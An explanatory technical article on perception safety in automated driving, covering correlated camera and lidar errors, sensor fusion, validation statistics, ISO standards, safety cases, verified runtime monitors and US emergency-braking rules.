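Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 1,000, and the car reacts if either detects something. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as heavy snow, that makes both fail together. The probability is then

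0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000008

or about one in 10,000. The second channel makes the system ten times better instead of 1,000 times better. Adding a third channel with the same weakness in snow leaves the figure at one in 10,000. So does retraining both networks until they make no independent errors at all. To get below it, engineers have to make the common cause rarer or add a channel that it doesn't affect.

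The same relationship can be written with a correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive an approximation for two channels that each fail with a small probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

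With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, this again gives about one in 10,000. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows that for rare errors, ρ is roughly the probability that one sensor fails when the other has failed. An engineer can therefore estimate ρ by checking how often the lidar misses people the camera misses.

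Berk and colleagues calculated how correlation between sensor errors affects a system of three identical lidars or radars. Each sensor measures 20 times a second and makes a dangerous error once in ten million hours. The system fails when at least two sensors are wrong at once. If the errors are independent, the system's error rate is 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. A correlation of only 0.00001 raises it to 3 × 10⁻¹², about seven million times higher. Even the higher rate would be excellent, but the example shows that a figure based on independence is of little use unless someone has measured the correlation. The numbers are hypothetical, and real fusion software is more complicated than a majority vote.

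A single cause can also affect successive measurements. A burst of rain lasting two seconds can spoil 40 measurements in a row, so waiting for several to agree gives less protection than the same number of independent measurements would.

### Common causes after the light reaches the sensor

Weather is the most obvious shared cause of sensor errors, but some others arise inside the car. Studies cited by Possenti and colleagues found that heat can shift the calibration of lidar and of radar.

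A calibration error between two sensors can make their combined data wrong even if each sensor's own data is good. If a knock turns the camera by one degree, the lidar points from a pedestrian 40 metres away fall about 17 pixels to one side of her in an image with 1,000 pixels per radian. Someone half a metre wide covers only about 13 pixels at that distance, so the points may all land on the background. Timing errors have a similar effect. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a timing error of that size can make one post look like two.

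Networks that otherwise have nothing in common can make the same errors if they share labels and categories. Annotators often draw one set of three-dimensional boxes for a scene, and developers use it to train both the camera network and the lidar network. Both networks then learn the same mistakes, such as low confidence for people sitting on the kerb, and have the same gaps, such as no category for a mattress.

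Software that processes the sensors' output can also cancel the benefit of redundancy. The Uber car in Tempe had three kinds of sensor, but all their detections passed through the tracker that kept discarding the woman's earlier positions.

### How often camera and lidar miss the same object

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often camera and lidar detectors miss the same objects. They ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same scenes from nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings. Of the 187,544 labelled objects, both detectors found 37.8%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%.

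From these shares and the corresponding ones for each distance, one can calculate how many objects both detectors would miss if their errors were independent:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
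| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The overall correlation is about 0.40. Distance explains some of it, because distant objects are hard for both sensors. But at every distance, the two detectors miss the same objects more often than independence predicts, and within ten metres they do so nearly twice as often as predicted. Objects with few lidar points are especially difficult. Among distant pedestrians with few lidar points, 82% were missed by both detectors. Both sensors may have recorded too little information about many of these people for a detector to find them.

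Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the predicted box overlapped the true one sufficiently when viewed from above, so these miss rates don't mean that a car would fail to detect half the objects around it. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres square, shifting it by about a third of a metre is enough to turn a detection into a miss. A planner might still brake for a pedestrian whose predicted position is slightly wrong. One can't assume that the correlation also holds for a system that misses one object in 1,000, because its remaining errors may have different causes.

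The size and shape of an object affect which sensor is more useful. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of the trucks. A cone reflects few laser pulses but can still be distinct in an image. The camera's contribution also depends on how well its network reads the image. The share of pedestrians found only by the camera was 6.4% with an older network, FCOS3D, and 13.7% with StreamPETR. Both networks used the same cameras, so FCOS3D probably misread many of these images, although part of StreamPETR's advantage may come from its use of earlier frames.

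### How often networks make the same mistakes

Errors can be even more correlated when networks read the same input. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise either handwritten letters or the small colour pictures in CIFAR-10. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for pictures. When each learned from a separate half of the data, the correlation fell only to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for pictures. Using different designs or different methods of setting the starting weights made almost no difference.

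The networks trained on separate letters were each wrong on about 10% of the test images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 1.1%, but the measured correlation implies that both were wrong on about 6.5%. Some of this overlap may come from mislabeled test images, or from letters so badly written that even an ideal observer would be unsure, rather than from shared misreading.

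Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation by adding a term to the loss that penalised networks for making the same errors. This could bring the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Feeding the networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a toy version of different sensors, was more effective, but the correlation stayed too high to provide the full benefit of independent channels. These were small networks tested on simple images, and the figures may be quite different for modern driving systems.

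### Knowing that something is there but not what it is

Two different sensors rarely provide exactly the same information. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) proposes making each sensor responsible for a subset of the information the car needs. Engineers then have to argue that the sensors together meet the safety requirement. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) calls this incomplete redundancy and concludes that the capabilities and failure conditions a set of sensors covers matter more than the number of sensors.

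In the case of the woman in the glare, a lidar could confirm that something about 1.7 metres tall is on the crossing. With enough points, it might also show that she is a person, but at a greater distance its data might not distinguish her from a post. Lidar does not measure colour, so a car with a blinded camera and a working lidar could avoid obstacles but could not safely cross a junction controlled by traffic lights.

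The missing class does not always matter. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, point out that misclassifying an obstacle is not critical if the car stops for it or avoids it properly. But a car that treated every object alike would hardly be usable. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor does not provide enough information to distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would be too cautious.

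Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues also write that backup sensors cannot deal with known objects that have an unusual appearance or setting, such as an overturned truck. This is true of a second camera connected to the same network, but it seems too strong for a lidar whose software checks only whether a space is occupied. That software can detect something solid in the way without having been trained on examples of overturned trucks.

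*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor of this kind. It divides the area around the car into a grid and uses lidar points to estimate the probability that each cell is occupied, ignoring points on the ground or on structures the car can pass beneath. The monitor then compares the grid with the main system's list of objects. An occupied cell that no listed object covers suggests a missed detection, and a listed object that covers no occupied cells suggests a false detection.

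The grid calculation does not use a trained network, so it does not share the main system's gaps in training. But it could classify an object lying flat on the road as ground, and echoes from fog could fill empty cells. The monitor is much better at detecting when the main system places an object too far away than when it places it too close. Buerkle and colleagues consider the second error less dangerous because it makes the car more cautious.

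Redundancy can also be incomplete in one direction, so Ferreira and Fallahi check coverage separately for each region around the car. Cao and colleagues found that lidar detected a larger share of objects than the cameras did, by 7 percentage points ahead of the car and 20 points behind it. They suspect that the rear camera's wider lens explains the larger gap behind the car.

### How fusion can discard the correct answer

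When channels disagree, the software has to decide which to follow. The simplest method is a vote among separate detectors. Suppose three independent channels each miss 1% of pedestrians and each report a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes:

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detection is enough | 0.0001% | 3.0% |
| At least two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 3.0% | 0.0001% |

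A majority vote reduces both kinds of error, but it can also overrule the only channel that is right. If glare hides a woman from the camera and a parked van's strong echo hides her from the radar, the vote is two to one against the lidar. Requiring all channels to agree is even riskier for anyone on the road. The Tesla in the Williston crash had such a rule, and Electronics360, a trade publication, notes that the car's perception system was "not fully configured for functional redundancy".

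Late fusion runs a separate network for each sensor and combines their outputs, often using their confidence scores. Suppose that, before any sensor reading, a crossing is equally likely to be empty or to have a pedestrian on it. The lidar network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. The camera network, which has received only a white patch, gives it 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. If the software treats these outputs as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds and gets 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. That is below a threshold of 0.5, so the software discards the lidar network's correct detection.

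The software makes a mistake when it treats a blinded camera's failure to detect a person as evidence that the person is absent. If a monitor recognised the glare, the software could set the camera's odds to 1 to 1, which would leave the combined probability at 0.8. Multiplying odds can also make a system overconfident. If two networks read the same image and each gives a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, the product of their odds is 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. But if the second network used only the same evidence as the first, the probability should still be 0.8.

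Early fusion combines the sensor data, or features calculated from them, inside a single network. The network learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor. It can use evidence too faint to produce a detection from either sensor alone, but it outputs only one list of objects, with no record of any disagreement between the sensors. Cao and colleagues criticise such weights because nobody can check before deployment where the network will rely on which sensor.

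A partial remedy is a map of how reliable each sensor is at each point around the car, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. Adding it to BEVFusion, a fused detector, raised the mean average precision across all classes (mAP) from 68.5 to 69.6. The same extra training without the map gave 68.8, and a random map lowered the score to 68.3. For GAFusion, which already adapts its weights more flexibly, the gain was only 0.1 and could be due to chance. The map doesn't include weather or lighting, so it would not reduce the camera's weight in glare.

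### Losing one sensor or degrading both

A network that always received both camera and lidar data in training may perform poorly when one of them goes blank. Developers can prepare it by blanking out one sensor at random during training, so that it learns to use whatever remains, but this cannot replace the missing information. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the lidar-only detector scored 65.5 mAP and the camera-only detector 55.0, compared with 68.5 for BEVFusion, which uses both sensors. These detectors have different designs, but the scores suggest that even a well-prepared fused detector of this generation would lose far more accuracy without its lidar than without its cameras.

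Errors in both sensors at once are usually more serious than errors in one. In the KITTI-C tests, the fused detector Focals Conv-F lost far more accuracy from simulated snow, which degraded the data from both sensors, than from noise in the lidar data alone.

Fusion can also conceal a failing sensor. According to Possenti and colleagues, methods that compensate for poor data do not by themselves identify the faulty sensor. In the earlier example, two channels together miss about one object in 10,000. If one of them fails unnoticed, the miss rate rises to one in 1,000, although the car may seem to drive as well as before. A car therefore needs to monitor each sensor separately, even if the fused output looks normal.

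### The case for separate subsystems

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, bases its driverless design on two subsystems that each build their own world model. One uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, Weast (2020) explains the underlying principle that engineers have to consider the redundancy and independence of the whole system, not the performance of one sensor in isolation. Weast was responsible for automated-vehicle standards at Mobileye, so he had a commercial interest in this view.

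The argument assumes that the subsystems rarely fail together. There are good physical reasons to expect this for glare and darkness. The case is weaker for misreadings, because both subsystems may have learned from the same labels and categories, and Cao and colleagues showed that separate sensors do not guarantee independent misses. But the design can be worthwhile without full independence, since a second channel removes about nine tenths of the misses even when the two channels' misses have a correlation of 0.1.

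The case for redundancy also assumes that developers can test each subsystem separately with far less data than the whole system would need. In Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable estimate, showing directly that a system is safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. With two independent subsystems, about 52 million would be enough, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them raises the requirement to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough to ignore would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Developers cannot test an early-fusion network in parts at all, because it has no separate channels.

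Weast counts only those sensing failures that would make the car violate a formal safety model, such as Mobileye's rules for keeping a safe distance. Failing to detect a car parked on the far side of the road, for example, may not matter. This leaves testers with fewer errors to consider, but they still have to show that the remaining ones do not coincide.

The design also requires both subsystems to work well. Buerkle and colleagues doubt that developers can make sufficiently different subsystems equally capable, and observe that the weakest often determines how the whole system behaves. If radar and lidar produce frequent false alarms, a car that brakes whenever either subsystem reports an obstacle will brake too often. A defender of the design could answer that the second subsystem doesn't need to match every ability of the first, because it can prevent collisions even if only the cameras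 can read traffic lights.

### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk has defended Tesla's camera-only design mainly in interviews and posts. He argues partly that people drive by eyesight, so images must contain enough information for driving. That is plausible in normal conditions, especially since roads are designed for human eyes, but a camera image may still lack enough information in low sun or fog, when people also find driving harder. A car can slow down in those conditions, as a careful driver would, but only if it recognises in time that its view is poor. NHTSA is investigating FSD's ability to do this.

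A sensor helps only if the software uses its data well. The cars that crashed in Tempe and San Francisco both had lidar, but both failed mainly because they misread their input and had poor rules for responding to misreadings. In Tempe, the lidar registered the woman more than five seconds before impact. Supporters of cameras alone can cite these crashes as some evidence that misreading is the bigger problem and that better training would help more than additional sensors. But more training cannot recover a pedestrian from a saturated patch of an image.

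Musk's most distinctive argument is that additional sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between them when they disagree. In principle, a second record cannot make an ideal observer worse, because it can always ignore the addition:

I(Y; S₁, S₂) ≥ I(Y; S₁)

Real fusion software is not an ideal observer and can easily choose wrongly when sensors disagree, as the odds calculation showed. A radar that reports overhead signs as obstacles may also cause needless braking. These are good reasons to improve the fusion or reject a poor sensor. But removing the second sensor does not correct the camera's errors, and it removes a disagreement that could have revealed them.

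A car without lidar or radar is also cheaper to build and has fewer parts to calibrate. If that lets a company sell more cars, it can collect more examples of rare scenes, which helps reduce misreading. Whether the saving justifies losing a sensor channel depends partly on who else can detect the errors. In a supervised system such as FSD, the driver can correct many of the misreadings that a camera-only system makes in clear weather. The driver is a much weaker backup in low sun, because the same glare can impair both the camera and the driver's vision.

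## Validating a learned perception system

A test shows only how a perception system handled the situations it encountered in that test. But before anyone trusts the system on public roads, its developers have to show that dangerous errors will be rare enough in all the conditions they designed it for. They need to know how often each condition occurs, how often the system fails in it, and how much evidence supports these figures.

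### What an average hides

Suppose a detector encounters a million pedestrians, 1% of them in fog and the rest in clear air:

| Condition | Encounters | Miss rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Clear air | 990,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 |
| All | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 5,000 | 199 |

The detector finds 99.98% of the pedestrians, but half of its misses happen in the 1% of encounters that are in fog. Each condition's contribution to the overall miss rate is its share of encounters, called its exposure, multiplied by the miss rate in that condition.

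A detector that missed one pedestrian in 20,000 in clear air and three in 200 in fog would also miss about 199 in a million overall, but people crossing foggy roads would be in more danger. The average also applies only to one mix of weather. In a region where 10% of encounters happen in fog, the detector in the table would miss 1,090 pedestrians in a million, more than five times as many.

*When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise a driving model tolerates and found that a single limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. It also points out that two disturbances can cause the same average error in the planned path but carry different risks, because one causes severe errors more often.

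### How many encounters without a miss

If a detector's true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean test rules out, at 95% confidence, every rate for which this probability is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

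To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in fog is below 1 in 100, testers need about 300 foggy encounters without a miss. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000 in clear air, they need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. A single miss in n encounters raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fog test would then need about 470 encounters.

A good detector can easily fail such a test. If it misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in fog, ten times better than required, the probability of 300 clean encounters is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, so it would fail about one attempt in four. The encounters must also be independent. Thirty seconds of video at ten images a second contains 300 images, but if they all show the same dummy, they count as little more than one encounter.

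In this example, 30,000 random encounters would include about 300 in fog, so ordinary driving could supply enough data for both tests. If a condition occurs once in 100,000 encounters, collecting 300 examples would take about 30 million random encounters. Testers therefore stage rare conditions where they can, and use weather records to estimate how often each occurs on real roads.

The same rule shows why test driving alone is rarely enough. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, at 95% confidence, that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who cause about one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 30 miles an hour for ten hours a day would take 25 years to drive that far. The paper also points out that any change to the software would invalidate the evidence.

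The numbers are smaller for accidents of all kinds. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, put the target for matching the average German driver at fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours. Under the 3/n rule, showing that a car meets this target takes 300,000 hours without an accident, or 300 days for the same hundred cars. But Popov and colleagues expect the real target to be stricter, and a company needs considerable confidence in its cars before it can put that many on public roads.

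One proposal is to gain some of this confidence from a model that divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at a junction, whether it is going faster than 15 metres a second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. In each hazardous state, the car can detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. Data from human drivers show how often cars enter each state, and perception tests supply the probability and duration of a miss. The model can then predict accident rates from far less driving than it would take to observe them, but the accuracy of its predictions depends on the accuracy of the figures for misses.

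### Objects whose frequency nobody knows

Testers can produce fog in a chamber and look up how many foggy days a city has. For objects that nobody thought of, they know neither how often the system will encounter them nor how often it will miss them. Testers can easily stage a mattress on the road once someone has added it to the list of test cases, but that list will never include everything that can fall off a lorry.

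The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for roughly estimating the probability that the next object will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of objects seen. Suppose people review 100,000 recorded encounters and find 40 kinds of object that appear only once. About 40 in 100,000 future encounters, or 0.04%, will involve a kind missing from the recordings. If the detector misses half of these objects, they add 200 misses per million encounters, as many as in fog and clear air combined in the earlier example.

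The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide objects into kinds, and it assumes that future drives resemble the recorded ones. The reviewers also have to find the objects themselves, because if they review only what the detector reported, they won't count the objects it missed.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards in systems with no faults, divides scenarios into four areas:

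| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: a pedestrian in clear air | Area 4: an unforeseen object that the car avoids anyway |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a pedestrian in fog that the detector handles badly | Area 3: an unforeseen object that the detector misses |

The standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) aims to reduce the number of known and unknown hazardous scenarios, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024). Developers first have to discover an unknown hazardous scenario (area 3), which moves it to the known hazardous scenarios (area 2). They then change the system or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable, which moves the scenario to area 1.

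Simulators can speed up the discovery. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), software writes layouts, such as a cluttered or narrow passage, and runs them in a simulator. If the vehicle violates a safety limit, the software flags the layout as a discovery from area 3 and saves it so that engineers can reproduce the test. But a simulator can only combine objects and effects that someone has built into it, so it is better at finding unforeseen arrangements of these than at finding objects or effects that nobody foresaw.

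ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) treats known and unknown scenarios in separate chapters. For known scenarios, engineers verify sensing, planning and braking or steering separately before they test the whole system. For unknown ones, they must estimate the remaining risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this risk must meet acceptance criteria that the developers set in advance. After release, the developers must also monitor the cars on the road and check, among other things, whether their risk estimate was accurate.

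Low sun and fog are usually in area 2, because engineers know about them and can measure their effects. Area 3 probably consists mostly of misreadings, for example of unfamiliar objects. But it can also include degraded sensing caused by an unforeseen combination of conditions, as when a new windscreen coating scatters light from a new type of street lamp.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 offers little guidance on how to build and check a neural network. To fill this gap, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It applies an extended version of ISO 26262 to problems caused by faults in an AI system, and an extended version of ISO 21448 to those caused by functional insufficiencies.

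The most relevant addition for perception is a causal model of how insufficiencies arise in an AI system, which developers use to derive safety requirements. There is also a life cycle for data sets, in which developers have to specify what the data should contain, analyse how gaps or wrong labels could cause harm, check the finished set and maintain it. This could prevent errors like those of the annotators who overlooked people sitting on the kerb. Once the car is on the road, developers collect field data and decide when to retrain, revalidate and reapprove the network.

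ISO sets no acceptable miss rate. It explains that AI systems vary too much, and change too fast, for it to set detailed requirements for the product or the process. Developers instead have to write a project-specific argument that the AI system is safe enough.

Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars, but conclude that existing standards still don't fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for systems that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. In February 2026, ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

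### A safety case for one kind of crash

Salay and colleagues propose a way to make that translation. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs begins with the crashes that perception errors could cause and works back to the error rates that testers can measure. For each type of crash, the limit is a product:

crash rate ≤ exposure × probability of a dangerous pattern of misperceptions × probability that the pattern leads to a crash

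In one test case, an automated car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. Its detector reads ten lidar scans a second. According to calculations and simulations, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five scans, at the worst moment would cause a crash. The tracker drops an object only after nine misses in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 scans.

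They measured the detector's miss rate on ordinary scenes and on crowded ones, which contain more than ten objects within 40 metres. They used upper limits at 99% confidence instead of the measured rates, and assumed that each scan is an independent chance to miss:

| | Ordinary | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
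| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 scans | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.00112% | 0.00886% |

The total is about 0.01%, or one dangerous pattern in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for 89% of it, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their share is large because there were few crowded frames, which makes the upper limit high. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the total would fall by almost nine tenths without any change to the detector. The calculation therefore shows developers where more testing would be most useful.

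Salay and colleagues assume an approach to a stopped car every 500 metres and count every dangerous pattern as a crash. At 40 km/h, there are 80 approaches an hour, which gives an upper limit of about one crash in 125 hours of driving. This is nearly 800 times the rate that Popov and colleagues give for German drivers. The limit is cautious and does not predict the actual crash rate, but it shows how much evidence is missing even for a single type of crash on clear summer days.

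The assumption of independence, by contrast, can make the calculated probability too low. Salay and colleagues concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. A 5% miss rate could mean that the detector misses every car in one scan out of 20, which would make 14 misses very rare, or that it misses the same one car in 20 in every scan. Even if only one stopped car in 1,000 were unrecognisable to the detector, the probability of a dangerous pattern would be at least 0.1%, ten times the calculated total.

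The argument also needs a limit for crashes that fit none of the listed patterns. Salay and colleagues mention a possible starting point, a list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported crashes. But the list comes from human drivers, who rarely crash through failing to recognise an object such as a mattress, so a neural network may cause more crashes outside that list than people do.

When developers retrain the detector, they can keep the structure of the safety case and recalculate only the miss rates, which is a major advantage over counting accident-free miles. But if they compare many versions on the same 67 crowded frames, they may choose one that happens to suit those frames, so they will need new frames for the final test.

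### Correcting perception while driving

A safety case has to show that perception errors are rare, and in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) try to make the errors that do occur less dangerous. Their software takes the output of a camera-based system that follows a lane and the car ahead, and works out which real situations could have produced it. The car then acts on the most dangerous one. If the network outputs a gap of 30 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 33 metres, the car brakes as if it were 22.

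To learn these ranges, Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 pairs of true situations and network outputs in the CARLA driving simulator, in 20 kinds of weather. They used the pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose parameters are probability distributions, so repeated runs on the same input give a range of answers. They then tested the method in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers.

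The car completed all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception, but only the nine with clear skies when it used the real networks. In the other 45, which had fog and rain, it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and in those the car took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the controller is safe when perception is perfect, if any action that is safe in a more dangerous situation is also safe in a less dangerous one, and if the range always includes the true situation. On test data, the range included the true situation only 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 remaining failures to the range missing the true situation. The controller seems to matter too, because the correction succeeded in all 15 foggy or rainy scenarios with one controller but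 in only six of 15 with another.

The correction makes the car more cautious whether fog removed information or the network misread it. It doesn't need to determine which happened, because it uses only the network's output. But it can correct only the quantities that Miao and colleagues included, such as the distance to the car ahead, and it has no range for a pedestrian who is missing from the output. It also depends on a second trained network, which may be wrong in weather unlike its training data. For validation, the most useful result is the 91.2%, because testers can measure this figure separately and require a higher one.

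### Keeping perception out of the trusted base

Jackson and colleagues try to make safety independent of learned perception. They use the term "trusted base" for the parts that must work for the system to be safe. If a small monitor can block any dangerous action, engineers need to verify only the monitor, the sensors, and the basic controls for steering and braking.

Such a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own perception can't do all three. For example, a simple monitor that stops the car whenever 10% of its lidar points are close would stop for snowflakes when it snows. With a threshold of 90%, it could miss a motorcycle. To reliably tell snowflakes from a motorcycle, it would need software that is again too complex to verify.

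In one design, the main system must prove to a monitor that it is safe to keep driving. A lidar echo from beyond the stopping distance shows that nothing blocked that line of sight. The main system removes the points it classifies as snow and submits the rest as a "certificate". The lidar signs the points electronically so that the main system cannot add false ones. The monitor checks whether the points are far enough away and close enough together, which is much easier than finding the right points. If neighbouring points are at most 20 centimetres apart, for example, any object both wider and taller than that would leave a visible gap.

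Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti. When they deliberately made the main system treat the points from the cables as snow and discard them, the monitor found the gap and stopped the car. The monitor had 32 lines of code, which they verified with a mathematical proof, compared with 2,162 lines for the main system.

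The monitor is effective against both degraded sensing and misread input, and it keeps the car from relying on a guess. If too few echoes return from a distance in dense fog, the main system can't assemble a certificate. If the main system misreads a branch as snow, the certificate has a gap.

The guarantee covers only obstacles above a certain size that are already in the way, not a thin pole or a child about to run into the road. The check cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, because both leave the same gap. Jackson and colleagues also designed certificates for lane markings, but had not yet verified the code. It is hard to see what a simple check for a traffic light could test, because most of the task is recognising the light. The guarantee assumes that the sensors are correct, so it fails if a lidar delivers false points.

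Learned perception can therefore stay outside the trusted base where a sensor supplies direct physical evidence, as lidar does for free space. Elsewhere, developers still have to validate the network. They also have to consider what happens when the monitor prevents the car from continuing, which Jackson and colleagues admit is a problem when stopping is itself dangerous, such as on a motorway.

### Photographs that a screening system refused

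Such refusals caused problems at clinics in Thailand. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save the patient's sight. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. Google had developed a neural network that checked for signs of the disease within minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examined its use in 11 clinics.

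To avoid wrong answers, the system rejected photographs of poor quality. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%. Many clinics took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly. The system could reject a photograph for slight blur or a dark area even when it could have made a confident prediction. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital, often on another day, which was hard for those without transport or time off work.

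High accuracy on the accepted photographs is a poor measure of how many cases the network finds at such a clinic. If it finds 90% of the cases in the photographs it accepts, and the disease is equally common among the rejected ones, it finds only about 71% of all cases directly. Whether the cases in the rejected photographs are found depends on what happens to those patients next.

Refusing to read poor photographs protects patients only if fewer people with the disease fail to visit the hospital than the system would have missed. In a hypothetical example, a system rejects the photographs of 210 out of 1,000 patients, and 21 of those 210 have the disease. If the system read the poor photographs and missed 30% of the cases, about six patients would be wrongly reassured. If it refuses and a third of the patients never visit the hospital, seven cases go untreated, and most of the healthy patients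 make an unnecessary journey.

When a picture lacks the necessary detail, a dark room or a better camera helps. If a specialist can read a picture that the network rejected, the clinic could send the picture to the specialist instead of sending the patient, and developers could retrain the network to accept more such pictures.

A nurse can retake a photograph that a system refuses to read, but a car on a motorway has only seconds to react, so its fallback has to work immediately. Developers should therefore report how often a system refuses to answer and what happens afterwards, as well as its accuracy when it does answer.

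### What the law requires

In the United States, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 on automatic emergency braking in May 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown summarise its main requirements in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). New cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 100 km/h and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically for vehicles at up to 145 km/h and for pedestrians at up to 72 km/h. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

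*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) amends the rule to correct an error in a test where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. The rule also requires a car to check its braking system continuously for malfunctions, including those caused only by an obstructed sensor, and to warn the driver when it finds one.

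Manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking standard by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing the deadline to 1 September 2031. The 2029 date remains in force unless the agency adopts the proposal, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests a final decision. An industry lawsuit against the standard was on hold in April, according to Harris and colleagues.

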